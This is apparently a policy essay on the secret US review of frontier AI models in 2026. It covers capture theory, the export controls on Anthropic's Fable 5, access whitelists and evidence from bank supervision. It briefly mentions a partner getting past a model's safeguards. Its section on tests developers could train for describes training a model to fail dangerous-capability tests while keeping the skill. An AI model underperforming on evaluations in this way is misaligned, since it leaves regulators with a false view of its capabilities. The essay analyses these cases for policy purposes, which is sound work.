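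The effect may be small. The framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models, and few companies can afford to train one. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 said the worry about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. Another interviewee thought developers weren't trying to build such barriers because they hadn't yet turned their models into successful businesses. That reason seems outdated, but the economist's point still seems right to me. The companies most at risk are probably those just behind the leaders, which could pay for a training run but weren't invited to the meetings.

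The critics' case is harder to make for open-weight developers. They are reportedly exempt, so some of the companies that didn't get to read the rules may have benefited. As long as the exemption lasts, the simple version of the entry-barrier argument doesn't apply to these developers.

However, an exemption is worth less to a company that can't read it, especially if its terms are as vague as reported. A company that releases some models openly and sells access to others may not know which of them are exempt. Officials could also change the terms without announcing it, which matters to an investor deciding whether to fund next year's model. A small company with a closed model gets no exemption and faces the same review as the large developers without having read the rules.

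This harm comes from hiding the rules. The government could remove most of it by publishing the framework while keeping the test content and results classified.

### Officials who profit from threats

Critics also fear that officials will pressure the industry. *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (McChesney, 1988) provides the economic theory behind this fear. Stigler had explained how governments create profits for an industry, for instance by keeping out its rivals. McChesney argues that politicians can also threaten the profits a firm already earns and accept payment for leaving them alone, which he calls rent extraction. *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, Sidak's review of McChesney's later book on the subject, compares the government in this theory to a pickpocket.

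McChesney gives the example of the federal beer tax. In 1985 nobody in Congress was seriously proposing to raise it, but brewers and wholesalers organised a lobbying coalition anyway. Members of the tax-writing committees regularly came to its monthly meetings and collected $2,000 appearance fees.

Another example is used cars. In 1975 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to start writing a rule on used-car warranties, and in 1982 Congress vetoed the rule. Of the 251 legislators who supported the veto and ran for re-election that year, 89% received money from the car dealers' association, averaging over $2,300 each. Of the 125 who voted against the dealers, 22% received money, averaging about $1,000. On McChesney's theory, the dealers were paying for relief from a threat that Congress had created. But the payments alone don't show whether Congress or the dealers started it, because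 the figures would look the same if the dealers had bought the outcome they wanted, as Stigler would expect.

Hidden criteria would help an official who wanted to extract money or favours from a company. A company that can read the rules can show that it has followed them and ignore any threat from the official, but one that can't has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever decides. The favours could include publicly supporting the administration's policies, offering the government a cheap contract or dropping a lawsuit.

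The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if the White House approves a model in secret, people may suspect that the developer has political friends or that the evaluators overlooked a critical flaw, and if it blocks one, they may suspect a grudge. Cato accepts that the government should classify details that could help someone carry out an attack, but it sees no reason to hide definitions and criteria. This kind of secrecy also hurts honest officials, because nobody can check that their decisions were fair.

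### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

The export controls of June 2026 are the best test so far of whether officials are using their power to punish. The Commerce Department's letter, which reached Anthropic on June 12, barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

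Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains the likely legal tool, an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's export-control bureau immediately require one company to get a licence, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. The bureau had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, was the first to give the administration's account. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that it could get past Fable 5's safeguards. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. On this view, the export controls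 were a last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that an unnamed official also said the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) tells a very different story:

- The letter gave no details of the government's concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence.
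- The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.
- In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them too.
- Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards.

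Anthropic argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the government did not publish its assessment. It had good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but less reason to withhold the standard the model failed to meet. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic's business suffered, which makes its warning more believable. In another case, the warning might come from a rival, and the public might never know.

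There are several reasons to suspect punishment. In March, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down over the limits the company wanted on military use. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that people attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted online that his department had kicked Anthropic out "forever". Most importantly, Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. If the models really were comparable, that would be fairly plain favouritism.

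There is also evidence that the controls weren't meant as punishment. Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic wasn't the only target, although this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received. The government also lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to the export-control bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. If the administration had mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic, it could have kept the controls for longer.

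The quick reversal doesn't rule out rent extraction, though, since McChesney's theory predicts a threat followed by a concession and then relief. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government was working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He may have meant only better safeguards, but the negotiations were private, so it's difficult to know whether officials asked for anything else.

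Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, gave the fullest official defence of the decision at a House hearing in July, covered by S&P Global (2026). A member of Congress asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. He said other departments had not reviewed the decision and the law didn't require them to. When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

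Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, but that its results had little influence on the decision. It attributes the decision instead to a struggle among Sacks, the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. CAISI's report could help settle the dispute by showing whether the testers found a serious danger, which would greatly strengthen Kessler's account, or only minor problems, which would do the same for the critics'. But the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

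When asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. This makes the voluntary framework look less voluntary. Regulators routinely threaten penalties, and that isn't sinister when a company can find out in advance what it has to do. But Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the same hearing that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies.

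Anthropic doesn't object to the power itself. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

I think the evidence that the process was arbitrary is much stronger than the evidence that it was meant to punish. The government acted against one company, under a standard it didn't state, without review by other departments. The episode also counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, because officials working in private were tougher on a leading developer than any published rule required.

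### Who gets early access

The government's choice of trusted partners raises the same worries, though less visibly. Before June, Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos, its strongest hacking model. Wingrove and Metz report that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had access through its invitation-only programme. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

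A place on the list is worth a lot of money because a software company with early access can find and fix flaws in its products before attackers get a similar model, and perhaps before its competitors can do the same. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership in September as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Officials hand out these places under criteria they haven't published. A company might offer a favour to get a place, or an official might ask for a favour in return.

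The administration can reply that it has to choose someone. If a model can break into hospitals and power grids, the organisations that defend them should get it first, and officials may know better than a developer which ones are most exposed. This is a decent argument for letting the government have a say, but it doesn't explain why the criteria are secret.

Outsiders cannot currently test for favouritism in these choices. To do so properly, they would need to compare companies that do similar work and check whether those with political connections were more likely to be approved. That requires the names of both the approved and the rejected companies, and the government has withheld the names of the approved ones. Its reason for withholding them suggests that developers propose partners from among their own customers. If so, a company left off the list might not know whether officials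 rejected it or the developer never proposed it, and officials and the developer could blame each other.

### What research on AI and capture can show

Two studies look at industry influence on AI policy more broadly. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024, more than two years before the executive order, so their results are best read as a record of that period. They contacted no one who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In each 40- to 60-minute interview, the interviewer showed the expert a table of ways that industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered.

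Besides agenda-setting and ordinary advocacy, experts cited industry influence over academic research in ten of the 17 interviews and information management in nine. Information management means withholding important facts or releasing only flattering ones. One expert's example was how little OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4. Information management is the channel most relevant to secret evaluations, because the developer's account may go unchecked if an agency relies mainly on the developer for information and the public relies entirely on the agency.

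The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors, so the entry-barrier argument was a minority concern in 2024. Some didn't see the revolving door as a major problem, while one thought it could eventually reach the scale seen in the defence sector. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes in finance.

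Interviews like these are good for learning about private dealings that leave no public record, but they can't show how common a practice is or whether it changed any policy. The sample was small and partly chosen for convenience, and the list shown to interviewees may have prompted them to mention what was on it. The questions were also about industry influencing officials, so the study offers little evidence about officials extracting favours from industry.

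Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), used news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, evading the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and evasion of the law. Disregard for existing laws alone made up 17% of the instances.

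The list is a useful guide to what to look for, including private meetings outside the regulated channels and involvement in rulemaking without a legal mandate. One could reasonably ask whether the White House's August meetings with selected developers fit either description.

The counts are much less informative. Birhane and colleagues state that they don't try to measure how much capture occurs. Many of their mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or complaining about unfair rules, would fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's test without evidence that policy shifted as a result. The articles were also hard to judge. Two people read each one, and before discussing their disagreements, they had picked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35.

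The choice of articles also made a large difference. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared with each other, and 40% of these described lobbying. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025, and 3% of those did. A count based on news reports depends on what reporters can find out, so if the same team studied the secret evaluations of 2026, they might find few instances simply because so little of the process is public.

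## The case that secrecy is needed and capture can be contained

The White House has barely defended its secrecy in public. In August an official told Axios that unclassified documents needn't be broadcast to everyone. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and that the White House had declined to comment. Lawmakers, developers and economists have made better arguments, which justify hiding some parts of an evaluation but rarely justify hiding the rules.

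### Findings that could help an attacker

A report on a model's hacking ability could contain a working attack. Even without one, attackers could use detailed tests to evaluate or improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. A criminal group could use a set of tasks graded by difficulty to choose which skills to train a model in and to measure its progress. Similarly, a biology report that identified the step in making a pathogen where a model helped most would point people to that step. According to Gizmodo, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports amid growing concern about both kinds of misuse.

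The best real example came in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private conversations began in the summer and that the administration asked the companies to pause the work. One fear was that China could steal it.

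If the companies had published everything in the summer, attackers would have had a head start on every bank and hospital that uses the older encryption. Newer standards don't have the same weaknesses, but switching to them takes time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

Still, the public now knows that the weaknesses exist, which standards are unaffected and what to do. The companies withheld only their methods, the findings themselves and the exact dates of discovery. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy can protect defenders only for a time.

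The Cato Institute's proposal would divide model testing in a similar way, by classifying attack details but publishing the criteria and the definition of a covered model. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, also listed that definition among the important questions the executive order left open.

A defender of secrecy can reply that disclosing even a threshold reveals information to an adversary. If the NSA announced that it starts to worry once a model can break into a certain kind of network, it would be hinting at which networks it can't easily defend. A rival state could also measure its own models against that threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI may have had a similar concern about the dates of their discoveries, which could help a rival guess how much work the discoveries took.

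This reply is convincing for an exact threshold, such as a score on a classified test, but much less so for a definition in words. The UK's AI Security Institute has already said publicly that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, so publishing a definition that covers such models would tell an attacker little more. California already requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk.

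The argument is also weak for open-weight models, because an attacker can download one and test it directly. The government has exempted these models from its testing programme. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the administration wants American open-weight models to become a leading choice worldwide.

The names of trusted partners are a harder case, because attackers could use a list of every organisation with early access to a powerful hacking model to choose where to steal that access. But Anthropic voluntarily named 11 of its launch partners for Mythos Preview, so it evidently thought the risk was acceptable for those 11. Attackers would gain little from learning how organisations apply to become partners or how long reviews take.

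### Tests that developers could train for

A test loses its value if developers can train their models on the questions. If the test measures dangerous abilities, a developer may even want a low score, to avoid a government review of up to 30 days. The developer could train its model to fail the tasks on the test while leaving it able to do similar ones. Bank regulators have a comparable worry about their stress tests.

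Good tests are also scarce. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about AI benchmarks, believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that frontier models were becoming too capable for the hacking benchmarks. An agency that has built a hard test therefore has a decent reason to keep it secret.

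However, tests that quickly become too easy don't need to stay secret for long, at least to prevent gaming. Once the best models pass every task, as Mythos Preview did on the 35 Cybench challenges it attempted, the test is no longer useful for comparing them. An agency could release old tasks that aren't dangerous in themselves, much as exam boards publish past papers.

The bigger difficulty is that an agency can prevent gaming only by hiding the test from developers. The White House showed its framework to leading developers and hid it from nearly everyone else, which is the opposite of what preventing gaming requires. The benchmark is classified, but the executive order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". This does no harm if a developer learns only that its model passed the threshold. If it learns the tasks, it could cheat even though they remain secret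 from the public.

So the risk of gaming is a good reason to hide the questions in current use, and perhaps the exact passing score, but not who has to submit a model or what the agency concluded.

### What developers share in confidence

Testing in the US is officially voluntary, so the government needs companies to want to take part. NIST says developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed. A company would be foolish to do that if it expected CAISI to leak the model or reveal how it worked. Companies might also withhold bad news if they expected it to reach the press. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly reported the cryptographic weaknesses, which is consistent with confidentiality helping.

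Officials may be franker in private too. In *US v. Nixon*, the 1974 Watergate case, the Supreme Court reasoned that people who expect their remarks to become public "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". The economics paper *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) quotes the ruling. An evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous might say so in an internal memo but write something vaguer in a report that the developer's lawyers will read.

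The UK's experience counts against the stronger versions of this argument. The AI Security Institute published its scores for Mythos Preview and was still one of the bodies that tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the June launch. Publishing results didn't end the institute's access, though one developer over a few months is weak evidence.

OpenAI did not publicly ask for hidden rules either. When President Trump signed the order, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for safety frameworks to come from democratic institutions with "broad stakeholder input" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

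Confidentiality could also distort what the public hears. In June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) praises CAISI's public reports on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including the security vulnerabilities it found. CAISI can test those models without DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download them. If CAISI published only on companies that hadn't shared anything in confidence, Americans would read about flaws in Chinese models but not in American ones, which would benefit US developers even if they hadn't asked for it.

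An agency that relies on goodwill also has a reason not to upset the companies it tests. The June export controls show that the US government has other ways to put pressure on a developer, so this dependence has limits. But defenders of confidentiality should acknowledge it as a drawback of the voluntary approach.

The need for candour justifies protecting the model, trade secrets and raw results, especially before release. But publishing the terms of participation seems unlikely to make a company less willing to share a model under them.

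### What the NSA knows

Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have access to the most capable hacking tools. He called the agency the home of the government's "real computational brains", according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Budd, a Republican, also thinks the NSA's expertise is critical. VandeHei writes that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to red-team the top models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses.

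The NSA presumably knows of software flaws and foreign hacking tools that it can't discuss, which helps it judge whether a model has found something new. Some of this knowledge would be difficult to move to a civilian agency. A column in Semafor argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on upcoming AI abilities, including offensive ones it would want to keep private anyway. But the column concedes that a completely secret process doesn't inspire confidence, and that nobody approves drugs or tests car safety that way.

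Expertise may also protect an agency from capture. An agency that can run its own attacks doesn't have to rely on what a developer tells it, which weakens one of the main channels of industry influence. The NSA may also be stricter than it appears. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the government's handling of the encryption problem.

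If this is accurate, the simplest fear, that secret testers will approve everything, is wrong. But VandeHei doesn't name the models or give the reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the administration treated similar companies alike. Rejections are also hard to reconcile with a scheme the government calls voluntary. Juan Londoño of Cato, who thought the order was a step in the right direction, still told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with.

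The NSA also has its own interests. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) adds, citing the New York Times, that the agency already uses versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to assess how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

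The same agency therefore both evaluates the models and buys them. It might rush a review because it wants the product, or prefer that a useful hacking tool stay off the market for a while. Either could lead to a decision that doesn't serve the public interest, though it would be capture only if the industry had brought it about. A June directive also told intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry. Such partnerships make sense for a buyer, but they create the familiarity that Kwak worries about in a regulator.

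Expertise is mainly an argument about who should do the testing. It doesn't require the NSA to work alone, and Himes wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. It also applies much more to hacking and codebreaking than to biology. And the agency can publish when it wants to. In October, for example, NSA (2026) announced joint advice on handling AI incidents, written with other agencies including NIST's AI centre, listed under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

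### Officials who avoid complaints

Publicity can make a regulator weaker. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) models officials who take no bribes and want to do a good job, but who also want to look competent to their peers and future employers. The regulated firm knows whether a decision was a mistake. It publicises only the mistakes that hurt it, so officials can protect their reputations by being generous to the firm.

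Suppose, using invented numbers, that an electricity company's costs are equally likely to have fallen or risen. The official who sets its prices should be tough and cut them only if costs have fallen. Able officials read the costs correctly 90% of the time and weaker ones 60%, and outsiders initially think an official is equally likely to be able or weaker.

If the official is tough and right, outsiders raise their estimate that the official is able to 60%. If the official is tough and wrong, the company complains and the estimate drops to 20%. After a generous decision it stays at 50%, because nobody finds out whether the decision was right. An official whose evidence points to falling costs can then expect the following:

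| Official | Expected reputation if tough | Expected reputation if generous |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56% | 50% |
| Weaker | 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% | 50% |

A weaker official who cares enough about reputation will sometimes be generous despite the evidence. They won't always do this in equilibrium, because then only able officials would ever be tough, and being tough would make an official look able.

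In Leaver's model, the bias arises when the public learns about only one kind of mistake. It disappears if nobody can reveal whether decisions were right, which seems to favour secrecy, but it also disappears if the public learns about every mistake, since a weak official can no longer hide their weakness by being generous.

The US system looks one-sided. A developer can complain about a tough decision, as Anthropic did in June, but the agency can't use classified evidence to respond. If the agency wrongly clears a model, the developer has little reason to mention it. Secrecy that binds the agency but not the company could therefore produce the bias that defenders of secrecy hope to avoid.

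Some assumptions in Leaver's model fit AI reasonably well. Developers usually know more about their models than the government does, and technical staff can expect to work elsewhere later. But Leaver also assumes that the firm knows for certain whether the official was right, and developers don't always know how dangerous their own models are. A serious cyberattack could also expose a lenient mistake, so leniency is riskier for an AI official than for one who regulates electricity prices.

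Leaver tested the theory on state commissions that regulated US electric utilities in the 1980s. If companies were capturing commissioners, longer terms of office should have allowed more time for corrupt relationships to form, and commissions should have opened fewer price reviews when costs fell. If commissioners were protecting their reputations, longer terms should have made them worry less about their next job and open more reviews.

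The data fit the second prediction. In the working paper, Leaver (2007) estimates that moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the yearly chance of a review by about 12 percentage points where costs had fallen most, and had no effect where they had risen most. Each extra year in term length was also associated with household prices that were about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, or roughly $7 a year for a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

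This evidence concerns job security rather than secrecy. Leaver also concedes that commissioners with longer terms may have had more time to learn the job, and that the data can't rule out that some officials would have taken bribes but companies found it easier to threaten them with complaints. Two of her remedies would increase publicity: support for critics on the other side, such as consumer groups, and independent public audits that report good decisions as well as mistakes.

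### Decisions that nobody can check yet

Prat offers defenders of secrecy a more useful argument. In his model, an official receives private evidence about the right decision and wants only to appear skilled. The public benefits from seeing the results of the decision. But seeing the decision itself can do harm, because the official may ignore the evidence and do what people expect a skilled official to do.

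His numerical example is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous. A skilled evaluator recognises every dangerous model but can only guess about harmless ones, while an unskilled evaluator always guesses. Evaluators don't know which type they are. If the public sees both the verdict and the outcome, calling a harmless model dangerous doesn't hurt an evaluator's reputation, because skilled evaluators make that mistake just as often as unskilled ones. Missing a dangerous model proves that the evaluator is unskilled. All evaluators therefore always say "dangerous" and are right 50% of the time. If the public learns only whether the verdict was right, evaluators follow their evidence and are right 62.5% of the time.

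In this example, publicity makes evaluators too alarmist. If skill mostly showed in recognising harmless models, publicity would make them too lenient instead. The effect also depends on skilled evaluators being better at recognising one kind of model than the other. Once they can recognise at least 75% of harmless models, evaluators follow their evidence even when their verdicts are public, and publishing the verdicts helps people tell good evaluators from bad ones.

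It is unclear how lopsided the skill of AI evaluators is, but another part of Prat's model fits them well. Prat finds that people are more tempted to conform when the results of their decisions are harder to observe. If the government blocks an AI model, nobody learns what its release would have done, and the harm from a model it clears might take months to appear. An agency can therefore fairly ask not to have every provisional judgement debated in public.

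Prat concludes that decisions should stay secret only until people can see their consequences. He notes that even Sweden, with its strong freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a decision until the government has carried it out. For AI, this supports keeping a review confidential while it is under way and perhaps for some months afterwards, then publishing the results and reasons.

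Prat's model also leaves out the regulated company, so nobody offers the official a job or a favour. The model therefore can't show whether the gain in honest judgement from secrecy would outweigh a greater risk of capture. Its case for secrecy applies to officials' individual decisions, not to the general rules they follow. A government can publish those rules before any evaluator has looked at an AI model.

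## Does confidential supervision make regulators lenient? Evidence from banking

US bank regulators issued more orders against troubled banks, and sooner, after a 1989 law forced them to publish the orders. Secrecy therefore seems to have made regulators slower to act. The evidence that banks caused the delay is much weaker. Publication also did some harm, because depositors withdrew their money.

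Banking is probably the closest comparison to frontier AI testing. Bank examiners see a company's private records, question its managers and sometimes work in its offices, but *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo, 2019) describes their decisions as "largely unobservable by the public". Courts often can't review these decisions, and the Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal law on how agencies make decisions, explicitly leaves them out. As a result, a president, an agency head or an interest group can expand or dismantle this kind of oversight more easily than a published rule.

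### When regulators had to publish their orders

A formal enforcement order requires a bank to fix a serious problem, such as too little capital or careless lending. Regulators use one when informal pressure has failed, and a bank that disobeys can lose its deposit insurance. Regulators have been able to issue these orders since 1966 but didn't have to publish them until August 1989.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, had proposed in 1985 to publish them. Banks warned that this would make depositors rush to withdraw their money. Only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the proposal, and it stalled until Congress required publication during the savings and loan crisis.

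Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, compare the orders from before and after the change. The secret orders were hard to find, and several FOIA requests for them failed. But when a regulator ended an old order after August 1989, it had to publish a termination notice, which named the bank and gave the order's original date. Kleymenova and Tomy used these notices to work out which banks had received secret orders, and when.

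They then estimated how likely a bank was to receive its first order in any given quarter between 1985 and 1997. Among banks with similar size, capital, bad loans and profits, a bank was five times as likely to receive one once the orders were public. (In their statistical model, publication multiplies the chance by e^1.61, which is about 5.)

The true increase is probably smaller. The study misses any order that began and ended before August 1989, because its termination was never made public. Orders usually took two to four years to resolve, so Kleymenova and Tomy went back only four years, but some of the earliest orders are probably still missing. If they missed half of the secret orders, the real increase would be roughly 2.5-fold. If publication made no difference, they must have missed about four-fifths.

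The 1989 law that required publication also gave regulators more power and resources, and the crisis left more banks in trouble. Kleymenova and Tomy got similar results when they excluded the years just after the law and when they controlled for how closely regulators watched each bank, but they concede that they can't completely rule out the effect of the extra resources.

The best evidence that publicity mattered comes from differences in local newspaper circulation. Regulators had their new powers everywhere, but they had more reason to worry about bad press where more people read the news. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022), the published version of the study, finds that regulators stepped in sooner and more often in counties with higher news circulation. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, citing an earlier draft, reports that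 after the change regulators in these counties were 40% more likely to issue orders and acted 31% faster.

Publication also made an order more painful for the bank, yet regulators issued more orders. A regulator who mainly wanted to protect banks should have issued fewer.

### What regulators paid attention to

Regulators also began to rely more on information that outsiders could check, such as the figures in banks' financial reports. The table uses the 2019 estimates. Each number compares a bank at the 75th percentile of a measure with one at the 25th, so 1.81 means the bank with more bad assets was 1.81 times as likely to receive an order.

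| Measure | Orders secret | Orders public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad assets | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| Capital relative to assets | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Profitability | About 1 | 0.76 |

While the orders were secret, a bank's capital barely affected its chance of getting one. This looks bad for the regulators, since capital absorbs a bank's losses. Once the orders were public, a poorly capitalised bank was much more likely to receive one. But the size of the shift depends on the data. According to Chicago Booth, a later draft that added secret orders from the National Archives put the change for bad assets at 1.48 to 1.75, about half as large as in the earlier draft.

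It could also reflect worse judgement. An examiner who finds a hidden problem may hesitate to issue an order if the bank's public figures look fine, because outsiders might think the order is a mistake. Prat's model predicts this behaviour when the public watches individual decisions. Kleymenova and Tomy can't tell whether regulators began acting on obvious problems they used to ignore or began ignoring hidden ones.

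The orders became harder to read. Chicago Booth reports that they grew 46% longer, contained more boilerplate and took another 5.5 years of education to understand. An AI agency that had to publish its decisions might similarly write them to avoid criticism, making them less useful.

### What publication cost the banks

The banks were right that depositors would leave. In the 2019 study, total deposits at banks with public orders fell by 3.2% to 7% relative to those at banks with secret orders. Uninsured deposits, which customers can lose if the bank fails, fell by about 25% relative to those at similar banks without an order. Martin, Puri and Ufier (2018), in *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, used one distressed bank's daily account records and found that uninsured depositors there also left after bad regulatory news.

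Kleymenova and Tomy's *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* finds that the withdrawn deposits went mainly to neighbouring banks and came back in the years after the order ended. This suggests that depositors were avoiding one bank rather than panicking about all of them.

Banks with public orders cleaned up their loans more than banks with secret orders had. But they were 36% to 45% more likely to fail, and they failed nearly nine months sooner, according to the draft that Chicago Booth describes. An early failure can be good if the bank was hopeless and would have lost more money by staying open, but it's a pure loss if the bank would have survived without the publicity.

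This also makes it harder to tell whether the extra orders were justified. Orders predicted failure much better after 1989, which could mean that regulators had previously left failing banks alone. But a public order can help cause a bank's failure by scaring away depositors.

The study is decent evidence that secrecy made regulators more lenient. But it isn't evidence of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because it doesn't show that banks caused the delays. Banks lobbied to keep the orders secret, but their stated reason turned out to be partly correct.

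Publication doesn't guarantee strict enforcement either. Banking Dive reports that Brookings researchers counted public enforcement actions from 2015 to 2025 and found declines at all three main federal bank regulators, with the steepest at the Federal Reserve. The count can't show whether regulators became more lenient or banks became safer, but outsiders could at least see the decline and ask about it.

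### Two examiners at the same bank

Regulators with the same rules can also differ greatly in how strict they are. Since the 1990s, state and federal examiners have alternated inspections of many state-chartered US banks, with 12 or 18 months between inspections. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation as a natural experiment in *Inconsistent Regulators*. The rotation follows a fixed schedule, so federal examiners don't systematically arrive when a bank is in worse shape.

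Federal and state examiners both give banks a CAMELS rating, a score that covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. The gap was widest for management, the part of the rating that leaves the most room for judgement.

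According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. The real gap may be larger than the estimate, because Agarwal and colleagues found signs that banks made their books look better before a federal visit.

States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay government bailout money. The 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* states that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" regulation, while the published version says only that it "may" do so. The softer wording seems right because, although the rotation makes the difference in ratings convincing, states with lenient examiners could have had more failures for other reasons.

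Agarwal and colleagues also looked for the causes of the leniency. Local unemployment mattered most, and state examiners seem to have gone easier on banks when the local economy was weak. Some states also had too little money or too few skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry.

The study shows that an agency's own incentives matter a lot, even when no company has captured it. An AI agency that worries about American developers falling behind China could go easy on them for much the same reason that state examiners went easy on local banks. But the study isn't direct evidence about secrecy. Federal and state examiners both worked in confidence, so secrecy can't explain why the federal examiners were twice as tough.

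Researchers could detect the leniency only because two agencies scored the same banks on the same scale. The US and UK governments have tested some of the same AI models, but they publish no common rating that would allow a similar comparison.

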